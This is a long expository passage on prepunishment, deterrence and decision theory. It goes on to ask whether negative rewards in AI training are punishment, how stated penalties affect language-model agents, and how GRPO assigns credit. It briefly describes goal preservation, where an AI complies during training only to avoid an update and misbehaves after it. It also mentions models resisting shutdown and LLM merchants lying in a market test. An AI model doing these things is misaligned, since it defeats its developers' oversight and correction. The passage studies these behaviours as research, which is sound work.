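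An employee who is fired on Monday protests that he was not planning to steal, because he doesn't think the money is worth the risk. His boss asks him to consider what he would have done if MegaTech had kept him on. On Friday, alone in the vault, he would have realised that the company only fires people on Mondays, and he would have stolen some money.

Greene argues that nothing an employee does on Friday can affect what happened on Monday. Someone who would never steal if there were the slightest risk of punishment could steal from the vault, since he would run no risk. Punishing thieves afterwards would deter him more, even if only a few were caught. It would not help if MegaTech gave predicted thieves half a dozen lashes on Monday and let them keep their jobs, because by Friday they could not avoid the lashes by being honest. Nor would it help to penalise only those who already intended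 on Monday to steal. That would give employees a reason not to form the intention, but no reason to leave the money alone once they were in the vault.

To work out whom such a policy would catch, Greene divides people by how they respond to the ordinary threat of punishment:

- The willingly compliant obey the law and would do so without the threat.
- The grudgingly compliant obey it only because of the threat.
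- The noncompliant break it despite the threat.

If a state replaced ordinary punishment with prepunishment, the willingly compliant would still obey and the noncompliant would still be ready to offend. But the grudgingly compliant would now offend if they got the chance, so the state would punish them as well. Greene expects that convictions would rise sharply unless people quickly changed what they wanted or found ways to restrain themselves. In Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report", which inspired the MegaTech case, the police instead convict very few people, because everyone knows that the police would foresee any crime.

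People can avoid punishment by restraining themselves if the police make their prediction late enough. Suppose John would kill his former wife Joan, but only if he had a gun. If the police make their prediction before he decides whether to buy one, his decision can't change it. But if they make it only after he buys a gun, he can escape punishment by not buying one. Greene therefore suggests that a state should not prepunish anyone who has not yet taken a substantial step towards the crime. The law of attempts already has a similar requirement, and on this argument it has the additional purpose of letting people avoid the penalty by not taking that step.

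### Predicting thieves and catching them

Most states that used prepunishment would probably keep ordinary punishment too. Let $a$ be the chance that the authorities identify a would-be thief beforehand, and $b$ the chance that they catch him afterwards if they missed him the first time. His overall chance of punishment is

$$a + (1 - a)\,b.$$

Greene compares three such systems:

| Reliability beforehand | Reliability afterwards | Overall chance of punishment | Chance a thief faces when he decides |
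|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| 10% | 80% | 82% | 80% |

The formula gives the same totals, which are $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ and $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$.

The totals apply only to people who are willing to steal at the risk they face on Friday, and the number of such people can vary greatly. For example, an employee might be willing to steal only when his chance of punishment is below 40 per cent. If the company catches 80 per cent of thieves beforehand and 10 per cent of the rest afterwards, he is willing to steal and has an 82 per cent chance of punishment. If it catches 10 per cent beforehand and 80 per cent of the rest afterwards, he would not steal, and he has no chance of punishment provided that the predictors make no mistakes about honest people.

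Greene concludes that a state should keep ordinary punishment much more reliable than prepunishment. This advice is about deterrence alone. Greene accepts that stopping crimes before they happen might do enough good to outweigh punishing so many people who grudgingly comply.

### People the courts could not punish later

Kaiserman defends prepunishment for a narrower purpose. He considers using it only on people whom the courts could not punish after the crime, like Algy, the speeder in New's story. He divides the people who commit a crime such as murder into four groups:

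| | Courts could punish them afterwards | Courts could not punish them afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Courts could punish them beforehand** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Courts could not punish them beforehand** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Someone thinking about murder does not know which group he would belong to, so he gives the four groups probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$. He puts his chance of punishment at $p_1 + p_3$ if the courts punish people only afterwards, and at $p_1 + p_2 + p_3$ if they also prepunish everyone in group 2. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, for example, prepunishment raises his estimate from 0.4 to 0.7.

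By the time he has his finger on the trigger, he knows that nobody has punished him in advance, so he cannot be in group 2. His estimate is now

$$\frac{p_1 + p_3}{p_1 + p_3 + p_4} = \frac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 0.57.$$

This is lower than 0.7 but higher than the 0.4 he would have expected without prepunishment. So the practice seems to deter him even at the last moment.

Kaiserman doubts that this is enough to justify it. The gunman is more afraid only because he has learned that he is not in group 2, and the authorities could tell him this without punishing anyone. They could send everyone in group 2 a letter saying that the recipient will commit a crime and be beyond punishment afterwards. Anyone who did not receive a letter would then raise his estimate to 0.57. The recipients would also learn that they could offend safely, but Kaiserman thinks there is no point in trying to deter them, because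 the authorities already know that they will offend.

Kaiserman seems to reach this conclusion too quickly. Suppose a man would obey the law if he thought he had a 40 per cent chance of punishment, but would break it if he learned from a letter that he had none. The authorities may correctly predict that he will offend after reading the letter, but he will offend only because they sent it. Prepunishing him could have the same effect, since he would then know that nobody could punish him later. To avoid creating criminals, the authorities would have to pick out people who would offend whether or not they learned that they were safe from later punishment.

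Kaiserman's better argument for deterrence by prepunishment concerns people who are nowhere near committing a crime. When their estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7, they have a stronger reason not to join conspiracies, keep bad company or let resentments grow, and their parents and teachers have a stronger reason to keep them out of trouble. These effects resemble the changes in preference and the self-restraint that Greene describes. The two differ largely because they consider different policies. Greene mainly worries about a state that relies on prepunishment instead of ordinary punishment, whereas Kaiserman would use it only where ordinary punishment is impossible.

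### Newcomb's problem

The employee in the vault thinks he may as well steal because he cannot change what happened on Monday. People who work on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, disagree about whether this kind of reasoning is good. The dispute began with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick.

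A woman stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains \$1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already predicted her choice, and put the million in box B if and only if the prediction was that she would take only box B.

Causal decision theory tells the woman to choose the act that will cause the best outcome. Her choice cannot change what is in box B, and whatever is there, she gets \$1,000 more by taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory tells her to choose the act that would be the best news. Learning that she had taken only box B would be good news, since she could then expect

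$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

dollars. If she learned that she had taken both, she could expect only

$$0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000.$$

Evidential decision theory would not keep the employee honest, because he can see that MegaTech has not fired him, whereas the woman cannot see into box B. His position is more like a version of the problem with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor fills box B only if she predicts that the person would leave the \$1,000 after seeing that both boxes were full. For someone who can already see the million, leaving the \$1,000 provides no further evidence that the million is there, so even under evidential decision theory she should take both boxes.

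According to Greene, giving employees lashes on Monday creates a problem of this kind. Firing them is more like a puzzle of Derek Parfit's, in which a driver finds a man dying in the desert. She will take him to the city only if he will pay her \$1,000 when they arrive, and she is very good at detecting lies. Under both theories, he should not pay once he is in the city. He knows in the desert that he would not pay, so he cannot honestly promise to, and the driver leaves him there. An employee who has reached the vault is like the man once he has reached the city. The employee already has what he wanted from the predictor, and under both theories he should take the money.

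Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third theory, on which a person should think of her decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. They compare the predictor and the person to two calculators. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both will show 7336, although neither affects the other. They say that the two results depend subjunctively on the same function. A good prediction and the choice it predicts are connected in the same way.

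An employee in the vault who followed this theory would reason that if his way of thinking led him to steal, MegaTech's model of him would have reached the same result on Monday and the company would have fired him. So he would take only his salary. Greene's claim that prepunishment does not deter people at the moment of decision therefore depends on which decision theory they follow, as Greene acknowledges.

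Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who follow their theory end up richer, because box B is nearly always full for them and nearly always empty for people who would take both boxes. They add that if a person would be glad to bind herself in advance to leaving the \$1,000, it makes sense for her to act as if she had. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that anyone who can see a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their theory also has a technical problem. It requires people to imagine what would follow if a function gave an output other than its actual one, which is rather like imagining that 6288 + 1048 did not equal 7336. Nobody yet has a satisfactory account of how to do this.

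Legislators can decide whether to use prepunishment without settling this dispute, but they need to know how actual thieves think. If most thieves think like Greene's employee, the threat will not deter them in the vault, even if their reasoning is mistaken.

Functional decision theory tells people to refuse some threats. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a program that, once started, will publish a victim's secrets unless he pays \$1,000. Publication would cost him \$1,000,000, but it would also hurt the blackmailer, so she starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay. Under the theory, he should refuse even after he receives her letter, because a good predictor does not blackmail people who would refuse. The same reasoning might support a sheriff who refused to frame a man for a mob that made its demands only because it expected the sheriff to give in. It would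 not support breaking the criminal law, which applies to people whether or not its threats deter them.

### Stating the condition

These ideas suggest a rule that officials may penalise a person only if he would have avoided the penalty by choosing otherwise. None of Greene, Kaiserman, or Yudkowsky and Soares proposes this rule as an answer to the problem of framing innocent people. The closest idea in their work is Yudkowsky and Soares's notion of a fair problem, in which the outcome depends only on how a person behaves in that problem. They think it would be unfair for a predictor to scan someone's brain and punish him for following a particular decision theory, but not unfair to reward or punish people for what they would predictably do.

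The words "chosen otherwise" are too loose. Suppose officials frame a man because he walked home alone by the river and has no alibi. If he had taken the bus, they would have framed someone else. His penalty depended on a choice he made, but not on the choice they claim to be punishing him for. The restriction should therefore say that a person must have been able to avoid the penalty by choosing not to commit the offence.

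Carritt's victim chose not to commit the murder, and the officials hanged him anyway. The restriction therefore forbids hanging him, however many lives it would save and however well the officials kept the secret. This conclusion is an inference and is not stated in any of these works.

It is less clear why a deterrence theorist should accept the condition. As with Sorensen's rule, incentives give her a reason to follow it in general, but not to refuse one secret exception. The framed man has a better reason to want the condition than she does, because it would let him decide by his own conduct whether the state punished him. His reason is very close to Hart's argument that people should have a fair opportunity to avoid punishment. The condition states Hart's requirement more exactly, but like his principle of distribution, it needs a justification other than the aim of reducing crime.

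Like Sorensen's rule, the restriction has trouble with the prosecutor who picks a name from the telephone directory and happens to frame the real murderer. The murderer's penalty depended on his choice to kill, unless the prosecutor was so anxious to convict somebody that he would have framed the same man for a murder someone else committed. The conviction seems equally bad in both cases, since the prosecutor had no evidence against him. The restriction therefore needs to be combined with a rule about evidence.

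### People who would have offended

The employee MegaTech fires on Monday has stolen nothing, so he is innocent in the ordinary sense. But MegaTech would have kept him if he had been going to take only his salary. The restriction does not clearly protect him, because there are two ways to understand what would have happened if he had chosen otherwise.

On a causal reading, we imagine him acting differently on Friday but keep everything before Friday the same. MegaTech has still fired him, so the penalty did not depend on his choice. This reading rules out all prepunishment, including the lashes for an employee who really does steal on Friday, and so resembles Sorensen's rule. On a subjunctive reading, we imagine a different decision and also change any prediction that depended on it. MegaTech would then have predicted that he would be honest and kept him on, so the penalty did depend on his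 choice. A deterrence theorist who adopts this reading allows the state to penalise people who have done nothing wrong.

These results are also inferences from the condition, but Greene and Kaiserman disagree in print about how to describe the case. Greene calls a penalty imposed before a crime prepunishment, even when it prevents the crime. Kaiserman denies that a penalty that prevents the crime is punishment of any kind, because there is no crime to punish. He accepts that locking someone up to avert a threat may sometimes be justified, but thinks it needs a separate justification.

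Greene's account of grudging compliance suggests another complaint the employee could make. He would have stolen only because MegaTech had stopped punishing people after they stole, and under ordinary rules he might have been honest for his whole career. MegaTech removed his reason to be honest and then penalised him for what he would do without it. Even if his penalty depended on his choice, he would have chosen differently under a better policy.

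### One decision-maker, two people

Suppose a machine makes an exact copy of a woman called Anna. The copy, Bella, has Anna's memories and way of reasoning. They would presumably make the same choice in the same situation, so their situations must differ for only one of them to commit a crime. Anna comes across an open safe and steals from it, while Bella spends the afternoon in a library. The police arrest Bella for the theft.

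The restriction protects Bella on the causal reading, because nothing she did in the library affected her arrest. It may not protect her on the subjunctive reading. Anna and Bella use the same decision function, and if its output had been to leave the money in an open safe, Anna would not have stolen it and the police would not have arrested Bella. So if Bella's choice means the output of this function, her penalty depended on her choice.

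Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss whether to punish copies for each other's crimes, so this too is an inference. But they describe a game in which someone keeps a copy of a woman called Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona and her copy both follow functional decision theory, so she always loses, while people who follow other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is intuitively unfair to Fiona, but admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely.

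The causal reading permits penalizing Fiona because, if we imagine only her acting differently, she no longer matches her copy and escapes the penalty. The subjunctive reading forbids it because, if we imagine their shared function giving a different output, the copy acts differently too and Fiona still incurs the penalty. In Bella's case, by contrast, the causal reading forbids the penalty and the subjunctive reading may permit it.

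We could protect both women by requiring a penalty to pass both tests, but this would forbid all prepunishment, since prepunishment fails the causal test. Or we could keep the subjunctive reading and add that the person penalised must be the one who commits the offence. This would protect Bella and the employee whom MegaTech fires, and would still allow Ben to fine Algy in advance. But the added condition would bring back the rule that only the guilty may be punished, which the restriction was supposed to explain.

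Copies made after a crime are an even harder case. If Anna steals first and copies herself afterwards, both women remember deciding to steal, and neither would face a penalty if Anna had decided against it. Contributors to LessWrong have disagreed about such cases. One thought that every copy should be fully culpable, since a thief could otherwise divide her sentence by 50 by making 50 copies. Another replied that a copy is only a very exact twin, and that we do not blame people for what their twins do. The threat of punishing Bella would deter Anna if Anna cared about her copy, or thought she was equally likely to wake up as either woman. It would not deter her if she cared only about herself and was sure that the police would take Bella.

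## Whether a negative reward is a punishment and whether it deters

Unlike a person such as Anna, a computer program can be copied. Companies that train AI systems regularly penalise programs for what they do. A program that deletes a customer's file without permission may receive a reward of −1, after which it becomes less likely to delete files again. This works differently from special deterrence, though it looks rather similar.

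### How a negative reward works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step, the system's policy gives each possible action a probability, and the system picks an action at random according to these probabilities. A person or another program then gives the action a number, called the reward. In a step called an update, a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more probable and actions with low rewards less probable.

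Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly with positive and negative rewards. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib explain in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that a model receives a negative reward for output such as a harmful or offensive message. They compare this to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors, which may teach it only to avoid the living room. Companies also train models on tasks such as coding problems, where a program can check the answer and reward a correct one.

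Suppose that a program can either delete a customer's file or ask for permission first. Inside the program each action has a score, $x_D$ for deleting and $x_A$ for asking, and the probability of deleting is

$$p = \frac{e^{x_D}}{e^{x_D} + e^{x_A}}.$$

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. Let $r_D$ and $r_A$ be the rewards for deleting and asking. The algorithm works out how quickly the average reward would change if it raised the score for deleting. This rate of change, called the gradient, is

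$$p(1-p)(r_D - r_A).$$

If deleting gets a reward of −1 and asking gets 0, the gradient for the deleting score is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (-1) = -0.25$. Raising that score would reduce the average reward, so the algorithm lowers it. The gradient for the asking score is +0.25. If the algorithm changes each score by the full amount of its gradient, the probability of deleting falls from 0.5 to about 0.38.

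Now suppose that the program gets −1 whatever it does. The gradient is $0.25 \times (-1 + 1) = 0$, so training changes nothing on average. Single updates still have an effect, because a simple algorithm uses only the action the program took and the reward it got. If the program deletes a file, the algorithm lowers the score for deleting by 0.5 and raises the score for asking by 0.5, so the probability of deleting falls to 0.27. If the program asks, that probability rises to 0.73. A short run of training could therefore push the program either way by luck. To avoid this, many algorithms subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. When every action gets −1, the baseline is also −1, so the updates are zero.

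Economists found that a penalty doesn't deter people who would suffer it whatever they did. Here too, only the difference an action makes to the penalty matters. Suppose deleting a file also earned a reward of $b$, and a penalty $s$ followed deleting with probability $q_G$ and not deleting with probability $q_I$. Deleting would then become less probable on average exactly when $(q_G - q_I)s > b$, which is the economists' condition for deterrence.

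### Training and deterring

The would-be burglar in the economists' model stays at home because she expects to lose by going out. The algorithm, however, changes the program's scores from outside, and would change them in the same way even if the program expected nothing and had no information about rewards. So an update doesn't require the beliefs and reasoning by which, on Sverdlik's account, a threat deters.

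The difference matters when the penalties stop. People who obey a law only out of fear have no reason to obey it once it is repealed. But a program trained to ask for permission goes on asking when it is put to work after training, even if nobody rewards it any more. In this respect a negative reward is more like breaking a burglar's drug habit than frightening him with a second prison sentence. Penalising one program also doesn't affect another that has its own scores, unless somebody tells the second program about it.

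Training and deterrence can work against each other. Arbel and colleagues describe "goal preservation", in which an AI system resists changes to its goals because it foresees that they would stop it from achieving its present ones. Suppose a program predicted that deleting files during training would lead to an update that changed its goals, and asked for permission only to avoid that update. The threat of the update would have deterred it in the full sense. But because it never deleted a file during training, it would never receive the negative reward, and it might start deleting files after training.

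### Whether stated penalties deter language models

A system is deterred in the full sense only if it has information that a penalty depends on what it does next, has an aim that the penalty would set back, and refrains for that reason. Researchers can test part of this by describing a penalty in a model's instructions and varying its size or likelihood, without updating the model.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models choose suppliers for an imaginary company. In one version, the instructions said that a state regulation required purchases over \$1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. For an order of toner cartridges, the cheapest certified supplier charged \$5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one \$2,800, so breaking the rule saved \$2,400. Some versions mentioned a fine of \$2,400 with an unlikely audit,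 \$4,800 with a possible audit, or \$7,200 with a likely one. The smallest fine would give a company that cared only about money no reason to obey, because even if the company were sure to be fined, it would lose only what it had saved. The largest fine would deter such a company if it thought the chance of paying was above one in three.

When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier. Adding the smallest fine reduced compliance from 100 per cent to 34 per cent in Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48 per cent in its Gemma 4. With the largest fine, Gemini's compliance returned to 100 per cent. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop with Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care centres, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, because they treated it as a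 price. By Okamoto and colleagues' own figures, five of the twelve models still complied every time when the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and added the smallest fine, although they say that information about penalties reduced compliance in every model. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, so some of the smaller drops may be due to chance.

Gemini's response to the larger fine resembles deterrence, but the company would have paid the fine, and Gemini had instructions to keep the company's costs down. An accountant can likewise warn her clients about tax penalties without fearing them herself. The experiment is therefore better evidence that some models take account of penalties on other people's behalf than that penalising a model could deter it.

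Okamoto and colleagues also tested something like general deterrence. When the instructions said only that a regulation existed and mentioned the smallest fine, Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, chose a certified supplier 8 per cent of the time. When they added that another company had paid a fine, it did so 92 per cent of the time. Gemini's rate rose from 12 to 80 per cent. Lewis had argued that a punishment deters people as long as they think the victim is guilty. Here the other company was imaginary too, so the report of a fine changed the models' choices even though there had been no offence and no fine.

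Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, directed the penalty at the model itself. They told nine models to get as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. Without a penalty, every model chose 3 every time. They then said that choosing 3 would also cause the model a moment of pain, with a stated intensity from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ usually chose 3 when the pain was mild and usually avoided it once the pain passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided 3 however mild the pain was.

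These choices depended on the size of a penalty the model was supposed to suffer itself, which is closer to deterrence in the full sense. But the researchers could not cause the pain they described, and the models may have been reproducing how people in their training data write about pain. The same doubt applies to other experiments, such as *Law in Silico* (2025), in which a language model simulated fewer thefts and assaults as the perceived punishment became more severe. The model was playing the inhabitants of several countries and may only have been predicting what they would do.

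*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested language models as players in a public goods game much like the one in Bonn. People contributed about twelve tokens more in the final round when they could punish each other, while the models contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less.

### Whether a negative reward is a punishment

Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, distinguish punishment as conditioning from legal punishment. Conditioning uses something negative, such as a loss of points, to train an animal or a machine. A negative reward that makes an action less likely is clearly a punishment in this sense, but the five-part definition that philosophers adopted in the 1950s requires more.

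Punishment requires an offence. A model that produces a threatening message may have broken its developer's rules, but training also gives low rewards for failed coding problems, and a wrong answer is not an offence. Even where there is a rule, the model may have had no information about it before the first penalty, like a shopkeeper fined for fireworks he sold before parliament banned them.

The penalty must also fall on an actual or supposed offender. Ungless and colleagues adopt Hanna's conditions that the person punished acted freely, wrongly and culpably. The program in the example deletes its first file only because two scores happened to be equal, so it's hard to see how it could be culpable. But Ungless and colleagues point out that people's wish to punish an AI system will depend on how the system seems to them, and that many people may think it acted freely.

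The condition about authority is easier to meet if the authority need not be a legal one. Schools punish children even though they aren't courts, so a company need not be a court to punish. When a program checks the answers, no person decides on any particular penalty, but the developers deliberately set up the whole system, like the people in Quinn's argument who switch on machines that retaliate against wrongdoers.

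The hardest condition to apply is that punishment must be painful or otherwise unpleasant. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) cites Robert Sparrow, who argued that machines cannot be made to suffer as punishment. Keeling and colleagues quote Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who think that feelings such as pain come from physiological states that language models don't have.

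Another reason to doubt that a negative reward is a punishment is that the formula for the gradient depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of −1 and 0 therefore have the same average effect on the program as rewards of 0 and +1. If the minus sign meant that the program was suffering, its developers could end the suffering by adding 1 to every reward, and the program would still learn the same behaviour on average.

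Other researchers take the possibility of suffering more seriously. Keeling and colleagues mention an open letter, signed by Yoshua Bengio and Karl Friston among others, which said it was no longer science fiction to imagine AI systems with feelings. They also note that scientists treat similar trade-offs in animals as some evidence of pain, such as when an animal tolerates more extreme temperatures to get better food. They consider the evidence much weaker for language models, which differ from us in what they are made of and how they work. Keeling and colleagues did not intend their game as a test of whether models have feelings. Their models also read a description of pain, whereas a model in training need not receive any description of its reward, so a negative reward might not hurt a model even if described pain did.

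A burden need not be painful, however. A fine can burden a rich man who hardly notices it, because it leaves him with less to spend on what he wants. Arbel and colleagues think a sanction can similarly affect an AI system by obstructing its goals, whether or not the system is conscious. On this view, an update that replaced a system's goals might be a burden, since the system would probably not achieve its old ones. But a positive reward for something else could replace the goals just as effectively, so the burden would come from the update and not from the reward being negative.

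If training does not burden a program at all, penalising it for something it did not do cannot wrong it the way hanging wrongs the framed man, but the penalty could still train the wrong behaviour.

### Why people want to punish machines

Many people want to punish AI systems even though they doubt that it would work. Lima and colleagues surveyed 3,315 people in the United States and obtained similar results from another 244. Participants read about harm caused by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated how much punishment the machines should receive at 1.42 on average, compared with 2.41 for the humans. They rated the machines' awareness of what they had done at 0.54, compared with 1.92 for the humans.

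Participants also rated whether punishing the machines would serve three purposes, on a scale where negative numbers meant that it would not. The averages were −0.75 for deterring the machine from future offences, −0.89 for retribution and 0.55 for reform. So on average they thought a machine could learn from its mistakes but not be deterred, which is close to the distinction between training and deterring. People who expected deterrence or retribution to work wanted more punishment, but those who expected punishment to reform the machine did not.

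Ungless and colleagues describe an older experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which people gave up some of their own money so that a computer that had cheated them in a game would get less. The participants later recognised that money meant nothing to the computer. Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which victims feel that nobody has been held to account for the harm, whatever the courts do to an AI system or the company behind it. They want more research into what the public expects, because very little has been done.

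Punishing a machine to satisfy its victims is closer to what McCloskey's sheriff does than to what Lewis's officials do, since the benefit comes from giving angry people what they want. It may seem better than hanging someone, if the machine cannot suffer, but Ungless and colleagues warn of "agency laundering", in which companies or individuals use an algorithm to distance themselves from harm they are responsible for. If deleting a program satisfied the public, people might not ask who had decided to use it.

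### Legal penalties for AI agents

Lawyers also disagree about whether legal penalties could deter AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that they could because such programs do not value money or freedom by default, which makes it unclear why a fine or a prison sentence should matter to them. Kolt cites Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's argument that a penalty will deter a robot only if its algorithm includes the cost of the penalty.

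Developers could try to build AI agents that cared about losing money or freedom, but Kolt thinks this might make matters worse. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it worked for, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. Penalties may also address the wrong problem. They can discourage disloyalty, which is often why human agents cause harm, but AI agents often cause harm because they are incompetent. If a customer service agent gives wrong information because it has never encountered a similar question, the threat of a fine will not improve its answer.

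Arbel and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that a penalty can deter an agent even if it does not value money for its own sake and has no training in obeying the law. If a user asks it to organise a poetry reading, it may need money and will certainly need computing power. A penalty that took these away would obstruct the reading, so a competent agent that knew about the penalty would try to avoid it. They accept that the law should often penalise the people who build or use an agent, but argue that this is not enough because those people cannot foresee or check everything it does, just as the law does not punish only Wal-Mart when a Wal-Mart employee commits murder.

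This is a good answer to Lemley and Casey, but it assumes that the agent is competent. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes an online market in which language models act as merchants and lose reputation when too many buyers complain. Some buyers complain about honest sales, so the penalty starts only when complaints exceed the rate expected from honest sales by a set margin. Let $d$ be the chance that a lie leads to a complaint, $f$ the chance that an honest sale does, and $m$ the margin. A merchant can lie in a share

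$$\frac{m f}{d - f}$$

of sales without paying any penalty. The harm such a merchant could do to buyers rose from 0.023 to 0.088 when detection fell to 30 per cent, and to 0.125 when false complaints quadrupled to 20 per cent. As in the economists' condition, the penalty works less well when honest and dishonest conduct lead to more similar results.

But a language model told to lie only as much as the rule would tolerate made false claims at a rate of 47 to 77 per cent, and its reputation collapsed. Perhaps it had a reason to lie less but couldn't work out how much less, which is closer to Kolt's problem of competence than to a lack of incentive. Better models may not have this difficulty.

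### Which system to penalise

Even if legal penalties can deter AI agents, courts would still have to find the right agent to punish. Arbel and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a user lets Anthropic's model Claude improve his internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheaper models to test nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because one of these programs has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheaper models no longer exist, the others insist they followed the user's instructions, and it is unclear whether the eighteen instances of Claude are one agent or eighteen.

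Arbel and colleagues look at goals to decide whether the law should treat offenders as one agent or several. They imagine identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame for what either does. If the other twin doesn't care about her sister, punishing the blamed twin won't deter the other, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, the blamed twin will gladly confess to her sister's crimes. Arbel and colleagues say the law must then treat them as a single agent and punish both whenever either offends.

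The same question arises for technical policies. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts), partly because models may try to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise will not have the effect Anthropic wants if goals belong to separate conversations instead of to the weights.

The rule for the twins lets deterrence determine who counts as the offender. The twin who confesses falsely has at least helped her sister escape. But suppose one copy of Claude breaks into a network while another, with the same goals, summarises a contract. If a court deletes both, it can say that it has punished one guilty agent and nobody else. Like Quinton's claim that nobody can punish an innocent person, this avoids the objection by changing what a word applies to. If deletion is a burden to the second copy, which did nothing wrong,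 we still need a reason to impose it.

Arbel and colleagues propose that the law create "algorithmic corporations", owned by humans and run by AI systems. Each corporation would have its own assets and a digital certificate for authorising its actions, so a court could fine it without deciding which program inside it had misbehaved. The systems in charge would have a reason to share control only with programs that had the same goals, since others might waste the corporation's money or break the law at its expense. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised corporations to run out of money and disappear. This might deter misconduct quite well, but it would give AI systems control of assets, and Kolt thinks this could set them against the people they work for. A fine would also leave less computing power for every program in the corporation, including those that had done nothing wrong.

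## Training penalties that fall on conduct that caused no fault

If a program's only action is to delete a file and it gets a reward of −1, the penalty must be for the deletion. But a language model may write a thousand words before it gets a score, or share the score with other models in a team. A low score then makes everything that led to it less probable, including the parts that were right.

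Penalising a model for conduct that caused no fault partly resembles punishing the innocent. A developer who penalises a correct line of algebra has made a teaching mistake, because the model becomes less likely to write that line again. Whether she has also wronged the model depends on whether training burdens it.

### Correct steps in wrong answers

Credit assignment means working out which actions, steps or agents were responsible for an outcome. One of the most common ways of training language models does very little of it. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, a model writes several answers to the same question. A grader then gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm turns each reward $r_i$ into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

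$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

GRPO gives every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that GRPO assigns credit between answers but not within them. If a model writes nineteen correct lines and makes an error in the twentieth, all twenty lines get an advantage of −0.58.

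*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which two answers to an arithmetic problem both begin, correctly, with 5 × 4 = 20. One then adds 3 and gets 23, while the other gets 24. The algorithm penalises the "20" in the second answer but rewards it in the first.

These two updates roughly cancel, since with one right and one wrong answer the advantages are +1 and −1. Over many answers, a step gains credit if the answers that contain it succeed more often than the others. Suppose that in the group of eight, a useful step appears in both right answers and in two of the wrong ones. Its total credit is

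$$2 \times 1.73 - 2 \times 0.58 \approx 2.3,$$

so the model becomes more likely to take the step even though two of the four answers containing it got a penalty. The trouble is that a model writes only a few answers to each question, and long answers rarely share their steps word for word.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often this kind of training penalises good steps in search agents, models that look up documents several times before answering. They counted a penalised search as probably correct if every document it found had also turned up in the searches behind a right answer. By this test, 43.97 per cent of the penalised searches by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B were probably correct. Early searches were especially likely to get undeserved penalties, because more could go wrong after them.

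Wu and colleagues multiply a search's penalty by $1 - c$, where $c$ is the share of its documents that right answers also used. If two of its three documents qualify, a penalty of −0.58 shrinks to −0.19. They had to exclude near-duplicate searches, because otherwise a model could avoid penalties by repeating a good search. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.70 on seven tests with their method and 49.15 with standard GRPO, under which the model collapsed into garbled text after 58 of 205 training steps. But they also increased the rewards for right final answers, so sparing correct searches may account for only part of the improvement.

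Other methods look for the mistake itself. In *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025), a second model finds the first wrong step, and an answer that goes wrong at the fourth of five steps gets a reward of 3/5 instead of 0. *My FAULT* (2026) describes a method for agents that have 30 steps to complete a task. In failed attempts, steps that achieved nothing got 3.67 times the blame they would have received if it were divided equally among all steps, compared with 0.48 times under GRPO. These figures come from single training runs and show only that the method found wasted steps. The attempt might have failed even if the agent had used those steps well.

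### Whether training needs penalties

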